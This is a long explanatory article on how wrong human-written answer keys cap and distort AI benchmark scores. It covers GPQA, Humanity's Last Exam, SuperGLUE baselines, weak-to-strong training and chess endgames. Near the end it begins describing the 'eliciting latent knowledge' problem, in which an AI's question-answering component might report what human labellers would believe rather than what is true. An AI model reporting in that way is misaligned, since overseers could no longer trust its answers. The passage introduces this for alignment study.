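# Ceiling effects in benchmarks with human-written answer keys

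## Answer keys and ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when test-takers score so close to a test's maximum that their scores no longer show how much better one of them is than another. Psychologists and education researchers have long known the problem from memory tests and examinations. In artificial intelligence (AI), it affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers and outside groups use to measure what a model can do. People wrote both the questions and the answer keys for many benchmarks. This worked well while models knew much less than those people. It is harder to defend now that models match or beat human experts on some of these tests, because when a model's answer differs from the key, the mistake may be the model's or that of the person who wrote the key.

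Much of the argument depends on two sets of difficult academic questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which expert checkers largely agreed with the question writers.

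The other set is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers sent a question to human review only if leading models at the time had failed it.

### How scoring works

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a question and its answer key, or key. The key is the stored answer used to mark a response right or wrong, and the key writer is the person who wrote the question and supplied that answer. Contributors to HLE also had to submit a detailed solution with each question. The solution helps reviewers, but only the final answer affects the score.

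Items come in two common formats. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks one of several options and the key is a letter, so blind guessing on four options succeeds a quarter of the time. In an exact-match item, the model has to produce a short answer, such as a number or a name. In HLE, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, and the rest are exact-match. Both formats are easy to grade, which partly explains their popularity. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists easy grading as part of the usual formula for such tests, along with text-only tasks that human experts can do in several hours.

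For multiple-choice items, a simple program can compare the model's letter with the key's. Exact-match answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5", so evaluators often use a second language model as an automatic grader. The HLE organisers prompt each model to write out its reasoning and then a final answer, and they use OpenAI's o3-mini to check that answer against the key, allowing for equivalent forms. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of models, also uses a language model for this check and allows a small tolerance on numerical answers. In both cases, the grader checks whether the answer matches the key, without checking whether the key itself is correct.

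Accuracy is the share of items on which the grader finds a match, so a model that matches 1,250 of 2,500 keys scores 50%. It measures agreement with the key writers, though people usually read it as the share of questions the model got right. The two are nearly the same when the keys and the grader are sound. A lucky guess earns as much credit as a proof. The HLE organisers saw models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and they encouraged question writers to change such questions, for example by altering the number of options. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard page for the benchmark, calls the key the "ground truth answer". This standard machine learning phrase is easy to take too literally, because the key is what one specialist wrote and other people approved.

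### The ceiling effect in test theory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, take their definition from a 2005 paper by Uttl. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that a substantial proportion of people get the maximum score or something close to it, and nobody can determine how able they really are. A score at the ceiling is then only a lower bound. If c is the highest possible score and y* is the score a person would get on a scale with no top, the observed score is

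y = min(y*, c).

On a test that stops at 13, people whose true levels are 14 and 20 both get 13. Wang and colleagues compare this to survival data, where researchers know only that a patient still alive when the study ends has lived at least that long. They distinguish the ceiling effect from an asymptote, a limit in the person beyond which further practice or information no longer improves performance. A ceiling effect sets in earlier, while the person still has ability that the test does not measure.

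Besides producing tied scores, a ceiling can make steady growth look as if it is slowing down. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 people who took a test five times and whose true scores rose, on average, in a straight line. They then recorded every score above 13 as 13, which put about 43% of people at the ceiling by the last occasion. This lowered the average on that occasion from 12.5 to 11.7 and the variance from 7.2 to 3.0. Without the ceiling, a standard statistical comparison correctly selected the straight line over a curve in 95.4% of 500 runs; with it, the comparison selected the curve every time. The ceiling also produced a false correlation, in which people who started higher seemed to improve less. Similarly, when benchmark scores flatten over successive models, the models may have stopped improving or the test may be unable to measure further improvement.

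Some health researchers use a rule of thumb that a ceiling effect is present if more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures, uses this rule. By the same rule, GPQA Diamond would have no ceiling effect, because no model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard had scored 100% as of September 1, 2026. But the top five models scored between 93.94% and 95.45%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, considers the test saturated and has stopped running it on new models.

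Saturation is the usual word for this in AI research, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give it a definition with two conditions. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be approaching the highest level that anyone has observed on the benchmark. If only the first condition holds, they speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. They measure how tightly the leaders cluster with an index,

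S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. S approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to SE. With Vals AI's scores for GPQA Diamond, S is about 0.97, well within the range that Akhtar and colleagues label very high saturation. It is that high partly because their default setting treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Counting all 198 questions gives an S of about 0.64, a moderate value. Under either setting, the gap between first and fifth is smaller than its standard error, so the order of the five models means little.

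For the second condition, Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the true ceiling, because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rarely available. This is practical, but it does not explain why the top models on GPQA Diamond have clustered at about 95% rather than 100%.

### Two ceilings

The maximum score is 100%. Two models that match every answer in the key both get that score, however different they are.

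The error ceiling is the highest score a test-taker can get by answering every question truly, given the share of flawed items. If 6 of 100 answer keys are wrong, a test-taker who gives every true answer scores 94. One of the makers of GPQA, in a post on a New York University site, calls this the "accuracy ceiling" and explains that models can still improve beyond it, but largely by predicting the mistakes that question writers tend to make. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished talking, similarly notes that accuracy much above the estimated share of correct labels would mean agreement with labeller error.

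A model can score above the error ceiling, unlike the top of the scale. It can do this by guessing, by sharing a misconception with the key writer, or through contamination, the presence of the test's questions or keys in its training data. A score above the error ceiling means that the model has matched some false keys. In the example with 6 false keys, a model that scores 96 has matched at least two of them, and it ranks above a test-taker who answered every question correctly.

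The error ceiling is also uncertain, because whoever estimates how many keys are wrong can make mistakes too. *TamilEOT* bases its estimate on one listener's judgements of short clips, and a few of those judgements proved wrong on a second hearing. In September 2026, Scale Labs wrote that leading models would in future begin to hit a "noise ceiling" on the original HLE questions, and it pointed researchers to a corrected version of the set for when that happens. The best score on its leaderboard for the original set is 54.8%, far below 100%.

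### Kinds of key error

A key error is an item whose key is false, outdated or not the only defensible answer, or whose question has no right answer. The GPQA maker's post mentions plain mistakes, ambiguous phrasing and questions that do not seem to have a correct answer. Keys can also become outdated when facts change. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of key error | Question | Key | What is wrong |
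|---|---|---|---|
| False key | How many prime numbers are smaller than 20? | 9 | There are 8. The key writer counted 1 as a prime. |
| Two defensible answers | Which city is the capital of Bolivia: Cochabamba, La Paz, Potosí or Sucre? | La Paz | The government sits in La Paz, but the constitution names Sucre. |
| No right option | What is 15% of 60: 6, 8, 10 or 12? | 8 | The answer is 9. |
| Outdated fact | How many member states does NATO have? | 30 | This was right in 2021 and has been false since Finland joined in 2023. |

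These items affect a knowledgeable test-taker in different ways. On the prime numbers question, anyone who gives the right answer will score zero. On the percentage question, a test-taker who knows the answer still has to guess what the key writer had in mind. The answer in the Bolivia key is correct, but Sucre should also be accepted. A model whose training data stop in 2021 will match the key on the NATO question because its knowledge is old.

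Grader error, unlike an error in the key, occurs when the item is sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader marks it wrong. For example, if the key is "2/3" and the model writes "0.667", a strict program that looks for the same characters will reject the answer. An evaluator can correct a grader error by running a better grader over the same responses, but regrading against a false key will still fail a correct response. Language-model graders avoid the crudest grader errors, but not all of them. Scale Labs warns that different graders and prompts can give slightly different results on edge cases such as acceptable precision, and it asks evaluators to document which ones they used. Epoch AI, in another issue of its newsletter, points out that every stage of running a benchmark involves choices that can affect the final result.

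### A disputed physics question

The NYU post discusses a GPQA question that critics on Twitter had attacked as faulty. In the question, a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, passes through a kind of noise called a depolarizing channel. The question gives a set of Kraus operators, matrices that together describe how the noise changes the qubit's state, and asks for the correct representation of the resulting state. One validator, an expert who answered questions to check their keys, objected that the wording attributes Kraus operators to a state when only a channel can have them. The post concedes this and adds that one operator has the wrong coefficient.

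Another validator, however, defended the marked option and blamed a careless mistake for their own different initial answer. This validator liked the question and said that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options satisfy certain general conditions. A physicist who later contacted the GPQA team also said that the marked answer was recognisably the correct one, despite the error in the question.

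Suppose a model uses the operators exactly as printed, works through the algebra, and chooses a different option from the one in the key. The grader gives it a 0. Someone who trusts the key can argue that the model should have seen past the misprint, as a good physicist would, while someone who trusts the model can argue that it solved the problem it was given. A second model that doesn't understand what a depolarizing channel is and guesses wrong also gets a 0, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

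More detailed records help only a little in telling model errors from errors in the key. The Stanford AIMS Lab stores HLE results as a grid with a row for each model and a column for each item, and each filled cell holds a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect. Unlike a single percentage, the grid shows which items a model missed, but each cell still records only whether the response matched the key. On Vals AI's leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, the top score of 95.45% corresponds to 189 matches and 9 mismatches. The 9 mismatches could come from model errors, wrong keys, or both, and some of the 189 matches may also be with wrong keys.

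## Whether a correct human key can show performance above human level

Suppose that every key in a benchmark is true. The error ceiling is then 100%, the same as the top of the scale. There is still an argument that such a test cannot show more than human ability:

1. People write the key.
2. A key can be no better than the people who wrote it.
3. A score measures agreement with the key.
4. Therefore, no score can show more than human ability.

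People write the keys of these benchmarks, though they may use computers and laboratory instruments to find the answers. A score measures agreement with the key. The conclusion that these benchmarks cannot show performance above human level therefore depends on the claim that a key can be no better than its writers.

That claim could mean that a key contains only what its writer knew when writing it, which is obviously true, or that it contains only what its writer could have worked out from the question alone. The argument depends on the second, stronger claim because the test-taker gets only the question, but that claim is false for many kinds of question.

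### Writing a question and answering it

Anyone who can do long multiplication can multiply the primes 6,841 and 7,919 in a few minutes to get 54,173,879. Finding the two primes from the product alone takes much more work. The simplest method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which means trying nearly 900 primes before reaching 6,841.

A computer can multiply two primes several hundred digits long almost instantly, but nobody has published a method that would let existing computers recover the factors from the product in a practical amount of time. One person with a laptop could spend an afternoon writing a hundred questions that ask for the factors of such products, each with a correct key. No expert could answer them, even with a computer, so the human-written key would be enough to show that a model scoring 100% had done something no person can do.

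A key writer can start with the answer and build the question from it. A chemist who made a compound knows what went into the flask and can ask which structure produced its spectrum. A historian with an unpublished, signed letter can remove the signature and ask who wrote it. Writers can also spend a week on one question, look things up and ask colleagues, while test-takers usually have to do without most of this.

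Not every question gives its writer such an advantage. A physicist who invents a problem about a falling chain and then derives the answer does the same work as the test-taker, though perhaps with more time. On a test made up entirely of such problems, a perfect score shows that the model can match each writer on the problems that writer chose. How far above its writers' level a test can measure therefore depends on how they got the answers, which cannot be determined from the score.

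A hard question can also reveal little about general ability. Factoring large numbers is a narrow skill, and a program that did it perfectly might be able to do nothing else. A benchmark of general ability needs questions that are hard for a solver, easy for the writer to key, and representative of work that people care about. Meeting the first two conditions is much easier than meeting all three.

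### Learning from a weaker teacher

One could similarly argue that a model trained on human-written answers can at best reproduce them, mistakes included. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this argument at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor.

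The experiment had three steps. The researchers first trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label a fresh set of examples. Its labels contained many mistakes, because the model was weak. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a good teacher. They scored all three models against the correct answers and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

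PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only copied its teacher would have a PGR of zero.

The students almost always beat their teachers. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers also added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered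 (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Results were weaker on chess puzzles and reward modelling. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the previous one, helped on chess but did little on the language tasks. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

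Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its teacher. Agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students had copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although all had trained on the same kind of flawed labels. In a few settings with the confidence term, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had learned from.

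Scoring such a student against its teacher's labels would be misleading. Suppose the teacher gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student gets 65 of those right and corrects 18 of the teacher's 30 mistakes. The student has 83 correct answers but agrees with the teacher on only 77, so with the teacher's labels as the key, the student scores 77% and the teacher scores 100%. The researchers could see the improvement only because they had better answers than the teacher's.

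The experiment does not show that a model can surpass people by learning from them. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were pretrained on much human-level work, which may have made the right answers easier to bring out. They also warn that future models may be better at imitating human mistakes than their large models were at imitating a small model's. For the language tasks, the correct answers were the datasets' own labels, which are also answer keys.

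Later work has partly explained the effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, for one class of prediction problems and under certain assumptions, that a strong model can beat its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Written as an inequality,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them.

A student that reproduced every label would never disagree with its teacher, so it would have no guaranteed gain. The same paper finds that the teacher's quality limits the student, and that too much training on weak labels leads to overfitting. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak teachers and models trained on correct answers, and proposes estimating which of the teacher's labels to trust. So flawed human answers need not limit a model to the accuracy of the people who gave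 them, but they can still make it considerably less accurate.

### Four human levels

"Above human level" is ambiguous because people perform very differently in different conditions. At least four comparisons are possible.

One way to define human level is the score of an expert working alone under exam conditions, with limited time. A test with a correct key can show that a model exceeds this level if experts answered the same questions and, for example, averaged 70% while the model scored 90%. GPQA reports human baselines of this kind from experts in the questions' own fields. Any such result is specific to the experts tested and their conditions, and a longer time limit or a better-paid group might raise the baseline.

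Nobody can outscore the key's writers on their own questions, because their answers are the standard. But the writers never took the test. For example, a writer can create a factoring question by multiplying two large primes, but would be no better than anyone else at factoring a product of primes someone else had chosen. A model that matches the key has reached the writers' answers without their notes and data. To find out whether it solves problems better than the writers do, an evaluator would have to give each writer questions by the other writers in the same field and score their answers in the same way as the model's.

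A panel of experts who discuss each question is harder to beat than a single expert, since members can catch each other's slips and share knowledge that only one of them has. A benchmark can still show that a model exceeds a panel if researchers record the panel's answers before revealing the key and find that it misses questions the model gets right. A majority vote is a poor substitute for discussion, because four experts who share a misconception will outvote a fifth who knows the answer and might have persuaded them.

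The last comparison is with all people, given unlimited time. No score against a human-written key can show performance above this level, because somebody already knew every correct answer in the key. This also applies to the factoring questions, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible divisor. Evidence that a model knows something no person does has to come from elsewhere, such as a solution to an open problem that a proof checker can verify.

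The original argument, that a correct human key cannot show performance above human level, therefore holds if "human level" means what all people could achieve with unlimited time, but not if it means what an expert achieves in an exam. Most claims about benchmarks use a standard somewhere between these two, and readers cannot tell which standard from a percentage without a human baseline.

### Breadth, speed and cost

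A model can also be above human level in breadth without being better than specialists in any field. Suppose a test has ten four-option questions in each of ten fields. A specialist who gets 9 of the 10 questions in their own field right and guesses the other 90 has an expected score of 31.5. A model that gets 7 right in every field scores 70, which is higher than any specialist's expected score even though the relevant specialist does better in each field. If the ten specialists each answer only the questions in their own field, they score 90 together.

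All three comparisons are fair, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone who needs advice on many subjects may prefer the model to any single specialist, but should still ask the specialist about a difficult question in that field. Humanity's Last Exam raises the same issue, because its question writers could cover the whole set only as a group.

A model can outperform a specialist on speed and cost even if the specialist would get every question right. It might give the same answer in two minutes instead of two days, and for a few cents instead of hundreds of dollars. Accuracy scores don't measure either advantage, so an evaluator has to record time and cost for both the model and the specialist.

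An advantage in speed or memory is also weak evidence of understanding. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), note that machines can outperform people fairly easily at arithmetic and at tasks that require a vast memory. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any accountant but could not do the accountant's job.

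### What "superhuman" scores in language tests compared

Language researchers faced these ambiguities several years before GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam appeared. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced eight English tasks, chosen because people did much better on them than machines. The first systems tested, which used Google's language model BERT, trailed people by nearly 20 points. By the time Declerck and colleagues reviewed the leaderboard, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place. The best systems were ahead of people on six of ten tasks, counting two additional diagnostic sets.

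Declerck and colleagues then looked at where the human scores came from. The table gives the best score among the five leading systems for five of the tasks.

| SuperGLUE task | Best system | Human baseline | Who the humans were |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 92.4 | 89.0 | Majority vote of 5 crowdworkers on 100 questions, 3% of the test |
| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences | 89.6 | 81.8 | Majority vote of 4 native speakers on the whole test |
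| ReCoRD: reading with common-sense knowledge | 96.4 | 91.7 | 2,257 crowdworkers, paid $3.60 an hour on average |
| RTE: whether one text follows from another | 96.0 | 93.6 | Majority vote of 5 annotators on 500 of 3,000 items |
| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning twice | 77.7 | 80.0 | Average of 4 annotators' scores, on 300 of 1,400 items in all |

The systems answered the full test on almost every task, while the people usually answered a small part of it. The resulting sampling error in the human score matters most when the difference between scores is small. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 3.4-point lead on BoolQ could largely be luck in which questions the crowdworkers received.

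These baselines also set a lower standard than an expert under exam conditions would. The annotators for the word-meaning task were not lexicographers, and most of the other participants were crowdworkers with brief training. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the gap on ReCoRD. They also question the result on MultiRC, where native speakers supposedly got 18.2% of simple true-or-false decisions wrong. It is hard to believe that people can't read more accurately than that. Some of the keys also contained errors. One item counts "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false.

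SQuAD is a set of reading questions whose answers are short stretches of a Wikipedia article. For the first version, the makers collected at least three workers' answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt, and used the rest as the key. The workers had about two minutes for every five questions. A worker who highlighted "in 1066" when the others had highlighted "1066" would have failed to match them exactly, despite understanding the passage. The best systems beat this human baseline by 8.3 points. They had trained on thousands of similar answers and could learn where workers tended to start and stop highlighting. Their lead shows that they predicted the workers' answers better than another worker did, but not that they read better than people.

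A system can also get the right answers in ways that do not carry over to new questions. Declerck and colleagues cite a test in which BART, a language model, had to answer questions from memory. Its accuracy on one popular dataset fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Even if every key is correct, a high score on familiar questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

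Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman language ability in the systems of the time. They add that, without a fair comparison, nobody could claim that people were still better either. Models have improved a lot since then, but to show that one beats experts, somebody still has to test experts on the same questions, with enough time and a good reason to try.

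### What survives of the argument

A correct human key can show performance above many human baselines. But questions that nobody can answer are left out of the benchmark because nobody can write a key for them, unless the writer has a shortcut, such as multiplying primes together and asking for the factors. This excludes many of the questions that could show a model is far better than human experts.

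A key that records the best human opinion can still be wrong, and a better answer then counts as a mistake. Chess provides an unusually clear example, because computers eventually settled a question on which experts had agreed for more than a century.

The question concerned the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the side with the knight sets up a defence near a corner of the board. They judged that the bishops win in most cases, but not if the defender reaches this position. According to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the endgame magazine *EG*, every authority since then had agreed. John Roycroft, its editor, had shown in 1972 that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner. He left open whether the defender could set up the same defence in another corner, but thought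 it looked possible.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, settled the question by exhaustive computation. Programs of this kind work backwards from positions in which the stronger side has already given checkmate or safely captured the knight, which they mark as won. Then they mark every position from which the stronger side can move to a won position, and every position in which all the defender's moves lead to one. They repeat this until they find no more wins. There are at most 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, ways to place five pieces on 64 squares, so a computer can cover every case.

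The bishops turned out to win in general, even from the position that Kling and Horwitz had considered safe. The win can take as many as 66 moves. EG describes a long middle phase in which the knight's side repeatedly tries and fails to rebuild the old defence. The king and knight end up at the edge of the board after about 23 moves "not to be found in any book". Roycroft cautioned against blind trust in computers in such unfamiliar territory, but found the demonstration convincing. In *Rook versus Bishop*, Müller and Haworth (2013) describe Thompson's result as a proof, but note that it ignores the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

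A chess benchmark written in 1980 could have shown the Kling and Horwitz position and asked for the result with best play and no limit on the number of moves. The key would have been "draw", and any expert reviewer would probably have approved it, since all the books gave that answer. A perfect player would have answered "win" and scored zero, while a student who had memorised the books would have scored full marks.

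A weaker player could also have done better at the board than in the examination. In *Brace of bishops*, a chess column in The Spectator, the writer recalls playing this endgame in 1975, when theorists still considered it a draw. He had no idea of the correct strategy, tried to crowd the enemy king and knight into a corner, and won the knight in 25 moves. That did not prove the theory wrong, because his opponent may have defended badly, but it does show that a player can succeed in practice without agreeing with the accepted answer.

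Experts have also made the opposite mistake. Müller and Haworth mention an endgame in which each side has a queen and one player has two extra pawns, on neighbouring files at the edge of the board. Experts had assumed that the extra pawns would win, but in 2005 the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that a well-placed defending king usually draws. A key based on expert opinion would have marked the better answer wrong here too.

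Even when experts have the right answer, a perfect score shows only a minimum level of ability. Chess players knew that a king and queen beat a king and rook. But in the early 1980s, according to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players who called this win quite easy repeatedly failed to achieve it against Thompson's database, which defended perfectly. On a test that asked only whether the queen wins, the players and the database would have received the same score.

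## How wrong keys limit and distort scores

In the imagined chess benchmark, a perfect player lost a point because of a wrong key that every expert would have approved. Real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items, and usually nobody knows which keys are wrong. Simple algebra can still show how a given share of wrong keys affects a score.

### The score formula

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 of its keys are wrong. On the 950 sound items, a model gets a point for every true answer. On the other 50, it gets a point only if its answer matches the wrong key. Let e be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the rate at which it matches the wrong keys. Its score is then

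S = (1 − e)a + em.

In this benchmark, e is 5%. A model that answers 90% of the sound items correctly gets 855 points on them. If it also matches one in five of the wrong keys, it gets another 10 points, for a score of 86.5%.

A test-taker who answers every question truly has a = 1. If the wrong keys are all plainly false, a true answer never matches them, so m = 0 and

S = 1 − e.

This is the error ceiling, which here is 95%.

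Rewriting the formula as S = a − e(a − m) shows how much a model loses to wrong keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a weak model with a = 50% and m = 20% loses 1.5 points, while the perfect test-taker loses 5. This is one reason a few wrong keys did little harm while models were weak. In *TamilEOT*, for example, the estimated accuracy of the labels is 97.1% and the best detector scores 86.13%, so most of the mistakes counted against the detector are probably real.

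The opposite situation arose early in spam filtering. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from users or outside reviewers contained more errors than the output of the best filters. In the 1,000-item example, a model with a = 97% and m = 0 has about 79 mismatches with the key, 50 of them on items where the key is wrong. Someone reviewing the mismatches to find the model's weaknesses would therefore be reading mostly correct answers.

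Wrong keys can also hide progress. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and a new version of a model improves from 95% to 96% on the items with correct keys. The new version also stops making the key writers' mistakes, so its rate of matching wrong keys falls from 20% to zero. Its overall score goes from 91.25% to 91.2%, which looks like no change even though the model has improved on both kinds of item.

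### Errors concentrated in one category

A small overall share of wrong keys can still badly affect one part of a test. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) simulated this for medical imaging, where researchers sometimes use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and then score other models against those diagnoses.

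In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had a disease and the model under test diagnosed every patient correctly. The labeller found all 1,000 sick patients, but it also labelled 10% of the 9,000 healthy ones as sick. That made 1,900 patients with the label "sick", of whom the perfect model identified 1,000. Its measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients it found, was therefore 53% instead of 100%, although 91% of all the labels were correct. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for a labeller that mislabels only 5% of healthy patients, but the same calculation then gives 69%.)

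The same thing can happen to the subject scores that benchmark makers publish alongside the total. Suppose a test has 500 questions, 20 of them in biology, and the only wrong keys are for 5 of the biology questions. The error ceiling is then 99% for the whole test but 75% for biology. A reader could easily mistake the resulting low biology scores for a weakness of models in biology.

### How a less accurate model can come first

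The error ceiling depends only on e, but the ranking of two models also depends on m. Suppose two models take a test on which 5% of the keys are wrong. Reviewers then correct the keys and rescore the same answers.

| | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Matches with wrong keys (m) | Original score | Score with corrected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Model B | 94% | 80% | 93.3% | 90.3% at most |

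Model A's corrected score is based on the assumption that the model is as accurate on the flawed items as on the others. Model B matched the false key on 80% of the flawed items, so it gave the true answer on at most 20% of them. Model B leads model A by about one point on the original test but trails it by nearly seven points on the corrected one.

The reversal happens because model B gains more from wrong keys than it loses on sound ones. Its extra matches with wrong keys are worth 5% of 80 points, or 4 points, while its lower accuracy costs it 95% of 3 points, or 2.85. In general, the difference between two scores is

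S_A − S_B = (1 − e)(a_A − a_B) + e(m_A − m_B).

If both models match wrong keys equally often, the better model stays ahead and the gap between them shrinks by only a twentieth. Their order can change only if they match wrong keys at very different rates, and a difference of 80% versus zero is extreme.

The damage from wrong keys is also limited, because the rates m_A and m_B cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points and the second term therefore cannot exceed e. On a test with 5% wrong keys, a model that leads by more than 5 points must be more accurate on the sound items. Most rankings on a leaderboard with scores from 30% to 80% are therefore safe, but wrong keys could change the order of the five best models if they lie within two points of each other.

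The same reasoning gives a range of possible accuracies for a single score. If a model scores 93.3% and 5% of the keys are wrong, its accuracy on the correctly keyed items could be as low as 92.9%, if it matched every wrong key, or as high as 98.2%, if it matched none. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived such upper and lower bounds for classifiers whose mistakes are related to the labeller's. Chavoshi and colleagues also found a wide range in their simulations. With a labeller that was 90% accurate on both sick and healthy patients, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% could appear to have a sensitivity of 61.8% if its errors and the labeller's never coincided, or more than 80% if they coincided as often as possible.

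### Ten wrong keys in a test of 198 items

Suppose a test has 198 items, the same number as GPQA Diamond, and 10 of its keys are wrong. Someone who answers every question correctly would score 188 points, or 94.9%.

A model that gets 190 points, or 96.0%, has scored higher than a perfect test-taker would. Either it matched at least two wrong keys, or there are fewer than 10 wrong keys. If there are 10 and the model missed 3 sound items, it must have matched 5 wrong keys to reach 190. If it missed 8, it must have matched all 10. We cannot tell from the score which of these happened, because a match with a wrong key can make up for a mistake on a sound item.

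Differences of a few questions are also hard to interpret because a test of this size is a small sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set that its makers could have written. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error of a score on n questions is

SE = √(S(1 − S)/n).

A score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 92% to 98%, or the score plus or minus about six questions.

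Sampling error describes how much a score might change with a different set of questions. On these 198 items, 10 of which have false keys, a perfect test-taker gets exactly 188 every time, so sampling error does not explain how a model got 190.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models each score about 95% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.2 points. One model would need a lead of nine questions before the usual test counted the difference as significant. But the models took the same test, and they probably found many of the same questions hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each item. Miller gives its variance as

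Var(A − B) = (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n,

where the covariance term grows as the models' successes and failures line up. If one of them had been lucky with an easy set of questions, the other would have had the same luck.

How much pairing helps depends on how many mistakes the models share. Suppose model A answers 190 of 198 questions correctly and model B answers 186. If B missed the same eight questions as A and four more, the standard error of the difference is only 1.0 percentage point. If they had no mistakes in common, so that A alone was right on 12 questions and B alone on 8, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points and pairing doesn't reduce it. Even in the first case, the evidence that A is better is weak. If the models were equally good, all four of the questions on which they differ would favour the same model one time in eight. With six such questions, all six would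 favour the same model one time in 32.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For two models near 95% on 198 questions, that standard error is 1.5 points, so a lead has to be about three points, or six questions, to be significant.

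Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of test questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers when it gets the same question again. In paired comparisons, the variation in answers is typically the larger source, and evaluators can reduce it by running each model several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

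Running model B from the table a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of its 93.3% score, but 4 of those points would still come from wrong keys. Pairing removes the effect of a wrong key only when both models match it or both fail to. When only one model matches it, the item still contributes to the difference between their scores and looks like evidence that this model is better.

### What can lift a score above the error ceiling

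A model's score above the estimated error ceiling has at least four possible explanations, with very different implications for what the model can do.

A model may make the same mistakes as the key writers. For example, if several textbooks repeat a misconception, the key writer may have learned it from one of them and the model from all of them. A model could also learn what sort of answer question writers tend to mark as correct, a possibility raised in the GPQA maker's post.

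*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general form of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers also want it to answer questions about what is really happening, such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers add a component called a reporter and train it on cases where people watched the video and answered the questions themselves.

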